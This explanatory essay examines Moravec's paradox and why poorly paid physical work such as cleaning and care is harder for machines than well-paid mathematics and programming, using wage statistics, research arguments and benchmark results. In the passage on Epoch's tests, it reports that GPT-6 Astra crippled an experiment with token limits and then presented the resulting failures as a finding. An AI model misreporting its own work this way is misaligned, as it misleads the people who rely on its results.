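# Moravec's paradox and the mismatch between wages and machine difficulty

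## What Moravec claimed and what a wage measures

Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which are easy for people, are hard for machines, while some formal reasoning, which is hard for people, is easy for machines. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote about it from the 1970s onwards. The observation concerns skills rather than pay, but some of the skills that engineers have struggled most to build into machines are also ones that employers can hire for very low wages.

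In May 2025, the median American housekeeping cleaner earned $17.07 an hour and the median software developer $65.38, nearly four times as much, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). AI agents now do a large part of the developer's work. They write, test and repair code, and often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Robots are at a much earlier stage with cleaning, even though most adults can do it without training. A San Francisco company is betting that humanoid robots can cope with cluttered, unpredictable homes, where earlier automation struggled, as Frandino reported in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026). This was still unproven in late 2026.

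### The claim of 1988

Moravec's best-known statement of the paradox is in the book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but hard, and perhaps impossible, to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old child. This claim is narrower than the slogan it became, because checkers and intelligence tests are formal, self-contained tasks and Moravec was describing the computers of the 1980s.

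Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He argued that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, refined by natural selection. Deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people have not yet mastered it. On this view, the difficulty of engineering a skill is roughly proportional to how long the skill has been evolving. The older skills are also unconscious, so they feel effortless, and people wrongly assume that the tasks themselves are easy. If he is right, a skill that feels effortless will probably be hard to engineer, but it doesn't follow that every skill that takes effort will be easy to engineer.

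Two years earlier, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had explained the same problem by what people are aware of. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986). People notice simple processes that work badly more than complex ones that work flawlessly. This lack of awareness adds a practical obstacle to Moravec's historical one. Programmers of the time worked largely by writing down rules, and nobody can write down the rules for something they cannot observe themselves doing. Philosophers and economists call such know-how tacit knowledge.

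Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, later wrote that early AI researchers took intelligence to be "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, symbolic integration and proving theorems. He said they did not count telling a coffee cup from a chair or walking from the bedroom to the living room, because a four-year-old does both without effort. Brooks went on to build robots that sensed and acted without a reasoning component. His remark about early researchers has some bearing on pay too, because researchers who rank problems by how few people can solve them will end up with a ranking somewhat like the labour market's.

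Before Moravec offered the evolutionary explanation, he blamed slow computers. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he observed that the hardest tasks to automate were those "that humans do most naturally", such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. He thought the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at the functions for which people have special wiring. The two explanations are compatible, since evolution could have supplied wiring that takes a great deal of computation to imitate. But if slow hardware is the main obstacle, the difficulty should shrink as computers get faster.

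### The flooded landscape

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, tried to work the schedule out. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

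1,000,000 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. That last step is the shaky one, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina, and that programs could imitate it as economically. Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could bring about a thirtieth of his brainpower to bear on chess. It isn't much of a check, as he had no independent measure of that fraction.

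Moravec also estimated that a human being does general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. So the same brain is far better than a 1998 supercomputer at looking around a kitchen, but worse than a pocket calculator at long division. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers mostly had about 1 MIPS to work with. On these estimates, that was at least a million times what a person can apply to arithmetic, and a hundred-millionth of what a machine would need to match everything a brain does. Visual tasks fell in between. Tracking a white line took 1 MIPS, and following a road took about 100. Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter, as a cleaner does on walking into any room, took about 10,000.

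Moravec illustrated the estimates by picturing human competence as a landscape, where the high ground is what people are good at. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power is water that slowly floods the land. It began to cover the lowlands around 1950, displacing human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills. Deep Blue had won its match, and a theorem-proving program called EQP had settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in Boolean algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. Moravec expected that at this rate the water would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2050.

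The broad order has held up well, but the picture's single water level is misleading. Moravec put social interaction on the peaks beside hand-eye coordination, yet chatbots were holding fluent conversations well before robots could wash dishes unsupervised. Raw computing power does not seem to explain which tasks are hard for machines, either. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain is about as fast as a single H100, a chip common in data centres, and suggests that the brain's advantage lies in the algorithms that evolution has refined for perception and movement.

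Moravec wrote in the 1998 paper that everybody lives on the mountaintops, but the lower ground is hard for people to reach, and "only a few of us work each patch". To an economist, this remark is about the supply of workers, and it matters more for pay than the flood does.

### What a wage measures

A wage depends on how much employers want a kind of work and how many people are able and willing to do it. The work's complexity affects the wage only indirectly, by limiting how many people can do it. Making a bed takes vision, touch and balance that roboticists still struggle to reproduce, but nearly every adult has these abilities, so employers don't need to pay much for them. Even a rare skill earns nothing if no employer wants it.

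Home care is a good example because demand for it is rising fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of home health and personal care aides, who help disabled and elderly people with daily life, will grow by 17 percent between 2024 and 2034, much faster than the average occupation. The median aide still earned only $34,900 a year in May 2024. The job typically requires a high school diploma, and some employers don't require one, so agencies that need more aides can draw on a very large pool of people.

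The MIT economists David Autor and Neil Thompson built a theory of pay and automation around this kind of scarcity in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (2024). The paper begins by comparing crossing guards, whose median pay was $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, whose median pay was $137,380. Both prevent collisions, and a bad mistake in either job can kill. But a short briefing would prepare most adults to take over a school crossing and hardly any to take over a control tower.

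In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which demand more expertise than others. The same task can be among the more expert parts of one job and the less expert parts of another. Automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. Automating the simple tasks leaves work that demands more expertise and that fewer people qualify for, so pay tends to rise, whereas automating the expert tasks leaves work that more people can do, so pay tends to fall. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarises research by Autor and three co-authors, similarly attributes the wage premium in new kinds of work to expertise that few people yet have.

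Scarcity pricing and Moravec's argument together suggest that the contrast between the cleaner and the developer is not a coincidence. If evolution built a skill into nearly everyone, it earns a low wage because almost anyone can supply it, and by Moravec's reasoning it is also hard to engineer. Programming is a recent skill that takes years of study and that comparatively few people have, so by the same reasoning it should be better paid and easier to engineer.

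The argument applies to skills, though, and employers hire people for whole jobs. A job's pay depends heavily on the scarcest skill it requires, whereas a machine taking over the job must manage the skill that is hardest for machines. In surgery, these may be different skills. A surgeon's income owes a great deal to long training and a licence, while much of the difficulty for a robot would be in handling soft, slippery tissue, which relies on the same basic vision and dexterity that a cleaner uses. High pay and high machine difficulty can therefore occur together without either causing the other. Licences, unions, minimum wages and danger also affect pay, for reasons that have little to do with how rare a skill is.

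Machines are also part of the supply. Clerks once earned a living by doing sums, but machines have brought the price of a sum close to zero. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider a future in which cheaper and more capable machines do the same to the price of human expertise in general. Today's wages therefore reflect a scarcity that machines have only partly relieved. If a machine can do well-paid work cheaply, the price of that work should eventually fall, unless law or custom keeps the machine out. So a mismatch between pay and machine difficulty may not last, at least for well-paid work.

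### What "hard for a machine" can mean

Pay is measured in dollars, but machine difficulty is less clearly defined. People who disagree about it are often answering different questions: whether any machine can do a task, how reliably machines do it, and how much it costs to have them do it. For household robots, the answers can differ widely.

Progress in what robots can do at all has been quick. In January 2026 the company Figure AI released a video of its humanoid robot, Helix 02, unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The robot took four minutes and performed 61 actions with no human help, as Ngo reported in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (2026). The roboticist Benjie Holson had set public challenges for humanoids, believing that home robots were 15 years off. Robots were meeting them within months, according to Scientific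 American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. These results show that machines can do such tasks, but they are weak evidence that machines can do them reliably in other people's kitchens, because a company that films its own robot can choose which attempt to show.

Reliability is a much harder standard. When the robotics company 1X opened orders for its home robot Neo, for $20,000 or $499 a month, Fortune (2025) reported that the machine sometimes fell over and still needed a lot of human help. In a trial with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, a person controlled it remotely for every chore, which roboticists call teleoperation. Driving was at a similar stage for a long time. Moravec wrote in 1998 that robots "drive cross-country", but more than two decades passed before the public could hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel.

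Moravec also considered cost. He asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one human being "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available." He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, which he took to mean a "brain" priced at about $1,000. A machine is cost-competitive at a task if it costs no more than a person would earn for doing it. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) put the price of a robot cleaner at €26 an hour, well above the $17.07 an hour that the median American cleaner earns. The comparison is rough because a household that hires a cleaning firm pays more than the cleaner's wage, a slow robot needs more hours, and a young company may be selling at a loss.

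A robot that costs $30 an hour to run would be cost-competitive with a software developer but not with a cleaner, even if it did both jobs equally well. Comparing a machine's cost with the human wage therefore tends to make low-paid work look hard for machines, even if Moravec was wrong. To test whether low-paid work is hard for machines, one has to measure what machines can do and how reliably, or compare their costs in dollars without dividing by a wage.

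### Pay and difficulty side by side

The table below sorts some occupations by whether they pay above or below the US median of $24.51 an hour, and by whether machines can reliably do much of the job's central work without a person guiding them.

| | Machines do much of the central work reliably | Machines do little of it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay above the US median** | Mathematics, programming, accounting | Surgery |
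| **Pay below the US median** | Taxi driving | House cleaning, home care |

Pay and machine difficulty are mismatched in the top left and bottom right cells and agree in the other two. Some placements are less certain than others. Cleaning is clearly below the line on pay. A cleaner needs to earn only $23.35 an hour to be in the best-paid tenth, according to *National Wages 37-2012.00* on O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. Driving falls on both sides of the line, since taxi and delivery drivers earn less than the national median and drivers of heavy trucks earn somewhat more. Accounting is in the left-hand column because of its calculating and record-keeping, but it also involves judgement, and somebody has to answer for the accounts.

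Hourly pay also leaves out how many people do a job. An occupation's wage bill, the number of jobs multiplied by mean annual pay, accounts for both. The next table gives Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2025 and the wage bills calculated from them.

| Occupation | Median hourly pay | Jobs | Mean annual pay | Wage bill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | $17.07 | 860,670 | $37,080 | $31.9 billion |
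| Home health and personal care aides | $17.21 | 4,305,810 | $36,120 | $155.5 billion |
| Taxi drivers | $20.24 | 41,050 | $49,930 | $2.0 billion |
| Light truck drivers | $21.57 | 983,300 | $48,770 | $48.0 billion |
| Heavy truck drivers | $28.19 | 2,062,040 | $59,710 | $123.1 billion |
| Accountants and auditors | $40.23 | 1,449,500 | $94,750 | $137.3 billion |
| Mathematicians | $60.92 | 2,030 | $129,260 | $0.26 billion |
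| Software developers | $65.38 | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250.0 billion |
| Surgeons | $177.66 | 49,380 | $364,360 | $18.0 billion |
| All occupations | $24.51 | 155,495,730 | $69,770 | $10.8 trillion |

The bureau surveys employers and leaves out the self-employed and anyone who works directly for a private household. Its count therefore misses many people who clean homes. It also misses most drivers for ride-hailing apps, which is why taxi driving looks like such a small occupation. The "mathematicians" category excludes the 47,670 people who teach mathematical sciences in colleges and universities, many of whom also do research.

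The annual figures also overstate what part-time workers earn, which matters most for care. For most occupations the bureau calculates annual pay by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full-time year, but many care workers are part-time. PHI (2025), a research and advocacy organisation for care workers, puts the median annual earnings of direct care workers at just under $26,000. That group is wider than the aides in the table, and the figure is a median rather than a mean, but if the average aide earned about that much, the wage bill for aides would be about $112 billion rather than $155 billion.

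Even the lower figure is more than 400 times the wage bill for mathematicians, although a mathematician earns about three and a half times as much per hour. Cleaners as a group also earn more than surgeons as a group. An occupation can therefore rank very differently by total pay than by hourly pay, which matters for any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that weights tasks by what people earn from them.

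## Why work that anyone can do might be hard for machines

Moravec's evolutionary explanation suggests why cleaning and care work might be both poorly paid and hard for machines. But a skill's age alone can't make it hard to engineer, because communication is very old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. In December 2024 Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reworked the explanation to account for such cases. He called the result speculative, but it is specific enough to produce forecasts about particular jobs.

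### Erdil's argument

The argument starts with how much information a brain holds. People have about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and what a person learns is stored largely in the strengths of these connections. At one byte per synapse, they hold 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though two bits per base pair would give nearer 750. By either figure, the connections hold more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genome cannot specify each one. It has room only for the brain's general layout, the rules by which it learns and some basic instincts.

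Moravec wrote of a billion years of experience stored in the brain, but on Erdil's account adults learn most of what they know about the world during their own lifetimes, and evolution designed the brain that does the learning. But a foal walks within hours of birth, so a small genome can evidently specify some skilled movement in advance. Natural selection designed both the ability to learn and these innate skills, and engineers have to find their own way of designing them.

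Erdil then estimates how much computing the learner uses. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts a firing as roughly one arithmetic operation:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

A person has lived about a billion (10⁹) seconds by age 30, so the brain's "training" by then has taken 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Erdil estimates that the leading AI models of 2024 had already used more computation than this, and far more data than anyone takes in over a lifetime.

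Epoch AI attributes differences in performance to computation, data and algorithms. If AI models match the brain on computation and data but still do worse at a task, the brain must have the better algorithm for it. This reasoning works only if the models really do match the brain on data for that task. They clearly do for text, but this is more doubtful for touch. Nobody has recorded what millions of hands feel as they fold sheets, so robots may be clumsy partly because they lack training data. Erdil allows for this in his forecasts, expecting automation to come earlier if machines can train on much more data than a person could ever see.

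The brain does not have better algorithms for everything, either. In 2024, many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them. Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that are old and that greatly affected survival and reproduction. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even in a laboratory, bacteria can take hundreds of generations to become mostly resistant to an antibiotic. Seeing and moving are both old and vital. Communication is old, but there was little pressure to improve it until human culture began to develop rapidly, because a gifted communicator gains little among animals that communicate badly. The reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too new for selection to have refined it much.

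This argument assumes that evolution had room to keep improving. If it had reached the best possible design for vision early on, the extra hundreds of millions of years would have added nothing. Erdil takes the weak performance of machines at some tasks as a sign that there was room, though he accepts that this isn't decisive. His inference is also close to circular, since that weak performance is what the argument is meant to explain.

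### Variation between people

Long selection for a skill should also make people similarly good at it. Erdil doesn't expect genes to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but he thinks they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. He suggests that people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outperform the median person. They therefore rank chess as harder than language, and language as harder than controlling their muscles, when the true order is the reverse. If he is right, then as a rough rule, the wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the sooner machines should be able to do the task.

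The gap is hard to measure because skills have no common unit. The fastest runners finish a marathon in about two hours and an untrained adult could walk it in about nine, so the runners are about 4.5 times as fast. A chess beginner given 4.5 times as long to think as the world champion would still lose. This suggests that people differ more at chess than at covering ground on foot, but time is only one way to score either skill. Practice also complicates the comparison, because nearly everyone practises walking from infancy while few people study chess seriously. Some of the uniformity in walking may therefore come from training rather than genes. Erdil treats variation as "one signal among many".

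He expected machines to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, software engineering, writing novels and music, and the remote parts of senior management relatively early. He expected them to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, because those jobs need dexterity. He did not consider a job hard for machines just because people do it in person. Teachers and pharmacists mostly work in person, but he did not think their jobs required complex perception or movement. His forecasts for mathematics and programming came true within two years, which counts in his favour, although AI models were already improving quickly at both when he wrote.

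### From variation to pay

Widely shared skills earn little because employers can easily find people who have them. If Erdil is right, the long natural selection that made a skill so uniform also produced algorithms that engineers can't yet match. That selection would then explain both why the work pays little and why it is hard to build a machine to do it. Erdil's article doesn't discuss wages, so this link to pay is an inference.

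Widely shared skills lead to low pay only when a job requires little else. Surgeons, for example, are on Erdil's list of workers protected from automation by their dexterity, but their training and licences keep their pay high.

Schooling provides another kind of counterexample. Most American adults can add up a column of figures or copy out a list of names because they learned to at school. These skills earn very little, yet machines took over such work decades ago. Pay tends to stay low when many people can do the work, whatever the reason, but a common ability is a sign that the work is hard for machines only if evolution produced it.

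### Whether there is a pattern to explain

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks the paradox itself is mistaken. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay, he pointed out that nobody had tested it. Testing it would require rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the two ratings against each other. A fair sample is hard to choose because AI researchers mostly discuss the tasks that interest them.

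AI researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer, because people's ability to do them shows that they are possible. They are also interested in tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because the resulting tools are useful. They rarely discuss the countless tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring an image's brightness, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Narayanan puts thousands of "NP-complete" problems in this last group. Nobody knows a method that solves these computational problems quickly in every case, and computer scientists have strong reasons to doubt that one exists.

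A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four groups, so that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. Researchers discuss every task in the two interesting groups, but only one in ten of the others. Among the 220 tasks they discuss, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is −0.82 (−1 would make them perfect opposites), entirely because of which tasks they chose.

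Someone on an online forum had earlier reached a similar conclusion by pointing to selective memory. People remember the surprising cases, such as a chess computer that can't pick up its own pieces, and forget the many that turned out as they expected. On this view, how hard a task is for people is a very poor guide to how hard it is for a computer. A reply in the same discussion questioned whether difficulty has a single scale. People differ only modestly at any one kind of task, while computers at any given time tend to be either far better or far worse than all of them. Within one kind of task, however, the order of difficulty may be the same for both, as when a long sum is harder than a short one for a child and for a calculator.

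Erdil thinks that human and machine difficulty are related because brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles. In his view, the same tasks would be hard for both if natural selection had not favoured some human skills so heavily. His position and the forum reply lead to similar predictions. Within one kind of task, the tasks that are harder for people should also be harder for machines, but when two tasks are of different kinds, the one that is harder for people may be easier for machines.

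### Narayanan's case against the explanation

Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary explanation. Moravec admired reasoning programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in closed domains like chess, where programmers can state all the rules, but they broke down on real-world problems. Reasoning about law or science requires common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines. Narayanan concludes that reasoning in general was never easy for machines. Human reasoning may depend so heavily on older abilities that there is no separate skill of abstract reasoning for an engineer to build.

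He suggests more ordinary limits on what machines can learn, which have nothing to do with biology. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately which moves led to a win, but nobody can give quick, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. Medical reasoning is limited by what medicine has discovered, for machines as much as for doctors.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026) argue that an intelligent agent's symbols must refer to some reality outside them, but that this reality could be digital rather than physical. If so, an agent might acquire enough common sense for online work without learning to grasp a cup. Their argument is theoretical, and they concede that having a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition.

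In January 2026, Arvind Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human expertise in open-ended fields, including scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". Later that year, AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, which weakened this part of his case. The results fit his remarks about feedback better, because a computer can check a proof quickly and nobody can check a legal argument in the same way. They also show how quickly a task that is hard for both people and machines can stop being hard for machines.

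Narayanan's last example is computer vision, which people cited for years as easy for humans and hard for machines. They stopped around 2012, when deep learning made computers much better at recognising objects. Most of the ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, but researchers had only just begun to run them on graphics chips. He concludes that robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time, and that people should not take comfort from its present difficulty. The breakthrough in vision counts against a purely evolutionary explanation, since vision is as old and vital as any human skill. It fits well with Moravec's earlier complaint that computers were too slow.

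The sampling objection is weaker against a claim about jobs, because the labour market has already selected which tasks people are paid to do. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding up columns of numbers, have mostly stopped being jobs. Few people earn a living from tasks that almost nobody can do, although fund managers who try to predict stock prices are a partial exception. The two mismatched groups could therefore be unusually common among jobs even if human and machine difficulty are unrelated across all possible tasks. The pattern among jobs is the relevant one for a definition of AGI based on paid work.

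### Computer tasks that take people minutes or hours

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, comes fairly close to the test that Narayanan described. It consists of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim or rebuilding a machine part in design software from a drawing. Two people estimated how long each task would take a skilled user, and the researchers used this time as a measure of human difficulty. The median was about 1.6 hours. To measure difficulty for AI agents, they scored five models on each task from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and averaged the scores. They counted a task as easy for agents if the average was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3.

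| Time a skilled person needs | Number of tasks, inferred from the percentages | Share that were hard for agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 38 | 76.3% |

Tasks that take people longer were more likely to be hard for the agents. This is the opposite of the popular slogan, but it is what Erdil and the forum reply would lead us to expect within a single kind of work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had similarly found that agents' success on software tasks depends mainly on how long the tasks take people.

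Short tasks were a partial exception, since only 11.1 percent of the tasks that a person can finish in under half an hour were easy for the agents. But that appears to be one task out of nine, so the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly half. The agents' average also includes two models with mean scores of only about 0.22 across the benchmark, so a task could count as hard even if the best agents did it well.

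XLANG Lab blames much of the exception on perception and timing. In one booking task, a person can easily close an advertisement that drifts around the screen. The agents worked from screenshots, and the close button had moved by the time they clicked on it. This example looks like Moravec's paradox, but the other evidence is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed half of the six tasks with constantly changing screens, a better rate than on any other type of challenge in the benchmark. In one of those tasks, a game, it avoided the timing problem by writing a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. Across all the tasks, agents had particular trouble with information that they had to infer or keep track of, and they often failed to check their work.

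The time people take to do a task is also a poor measure of how well it pays. A professor and an assistant take about as long to file an expenses claim, but the professor may earn several times as much per hour. A task can also take a long time because it is tedious, not because few people can do it. The benchmark therefore gives good reason to doubt that human and machine difficulty are opposites in computer work, but it can't show whether better-paid computer work is harder for machines.

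### Questions that almost anyone can answer

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers, contains 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers arranged the questions in groups of four close variants, each built from an original question. They kept an original only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

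This exam deliberately uses the kind of selection that Arvind Narayanan complained about. It is good at finding easy questions that models fail, but it can't show how common such questions are. Even though the selection worked against them, the five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They weren't fully consistent, though, and their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts.

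Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that reliability matters more when a job strings together many small judgements. If a machine is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 23 judgements right in a row is just under half. A cleaner makes more than 23 judgements in a single room. Most of them are probably easier for a machine than questions chosen to make it fail, and a robot can often look again, so the calculation is an illustration rather than an estimate for cleaning.

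Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, partly because 316 of the exam's 544 questions, or 58 percent, include an image, as Rojas reports. But models still got questions with images wrong at least about twice as often as questions with text alone. Misjudging a position, direction or path caused 31 percent of all errors, and miscounting objects caused 23 percent. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. That fits the view of Moravec and Minsky that seeing depends on processes other than deliberate thought.

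Two other benchmarks from late 2026 support the finding about perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning tasks. Errors in perception accounted for 53 percent of them, and errors in abstract reasoning for only 5 percent. Another 41 percent came from failing to infer something that the picture did not show directly, which is close to what Narayanan means by common sense. The low figure for abstract reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tasks were about intuition.

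*HumanSightBench* (2026) deals better with the problem of selection. It argues that a test of human-level vision should establish, independently of how models perform, that people can solve its questions. Models still showed consistent weaknesses on the 2,876 questions collected on that principle, so their trouble with simple visual tasks is not just a result of picking questions that models had already failed.

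None of these visual tests required a machine to move anything. A cleaner has to notice a sock under the bed and then reach in and pick it up, and the tests cover only the first of these steps.

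## Mathematics and programming: well-paid work that machines learned early

Mathematicians and programmers can do nearly all their work at a keyboard, so the weaknesses in vision and movement that hold robots back matter little in these fields. In under a year and a half, AI went from failing most research-level exam problems in mathematics to settling one of the subject's most famous open questions.

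### From exam questions to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to a launch report by Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. The problems are research-level, but each has a definite answer that its author already knows. The model doesn't have to decide which question is worth asking, and a computer can mark its answer.

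Open problems have no answer key. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, gives OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That success rate would be unacceptable in accounting, but it is very useful in mathematics, provided that someone can tell the successes from the failures.

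Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a programming language in which they can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. About 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three of the manuscripts that came without Lean code because of a sign error.

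Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main result is right, because the code may prove something else. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem, according to a passage of the Xena post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

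The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed much stricter checks. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to its expected value. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later, volunteers certified in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code compiles, that it proves the correct statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

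*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was a way to imitate, for ordinary whole numbers, a method that had already worked for a related problem about curves. This took a great deal of invention, but the goal had been fixed for 167 years and everyone agreed on what a proof would have to establish.

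### Writing code and releasing software

According to Linford's *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (2026), Anthropic was reporting by November 2026 that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's new code. The figure comes from the company that sells Claude, and it doesn't measure how much of an engineer's work Claude does. An engineer who writes hardly any code may still spend all day deciding what to build and reviewing what the model wrote.

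Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and tried it on practical tasks, using more than 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). It judged Astra to be one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's combined scores, while its 164 in software engineering was behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

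Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. One explanation is that writing code was never the slowest part of the job. People still have to agree on what a product should do, test it and take responsibility for it before releasing it. Some of the extra code may also have gone into unreleased internal tools, in which case the release figures understate the increase in finished software.

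### What models still do badly

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, which includes coding, data analysis, planning research and designing graphics (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same standards Epoch uses for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

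The models did better when the task was clearly defined. In one open-ended task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to copy from but still produced a cluttered chart.

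Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Leaving out tasks that models have mastered makes the models look further from doing the whole job than they are.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met its standard for employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports averages of 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

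Mathematicians also do more than prove theorems. Most in the US are paid to teach, and a teacher has to understand a proof. Maier points out that when Alpöge released his proof, no one, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge drafted a version in ordinary prose with Claude, and it ran past 250,000 pages. He expects people to simplify it greatly.

AI has also made checking proofs in Lean, once a task for experts, routine. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model check their own papers. Some enthusiasts want to translate all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting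 damage. Lean's kernel checks whether proofs are valid, but not whether mathematicians will be able to build on a library of them.

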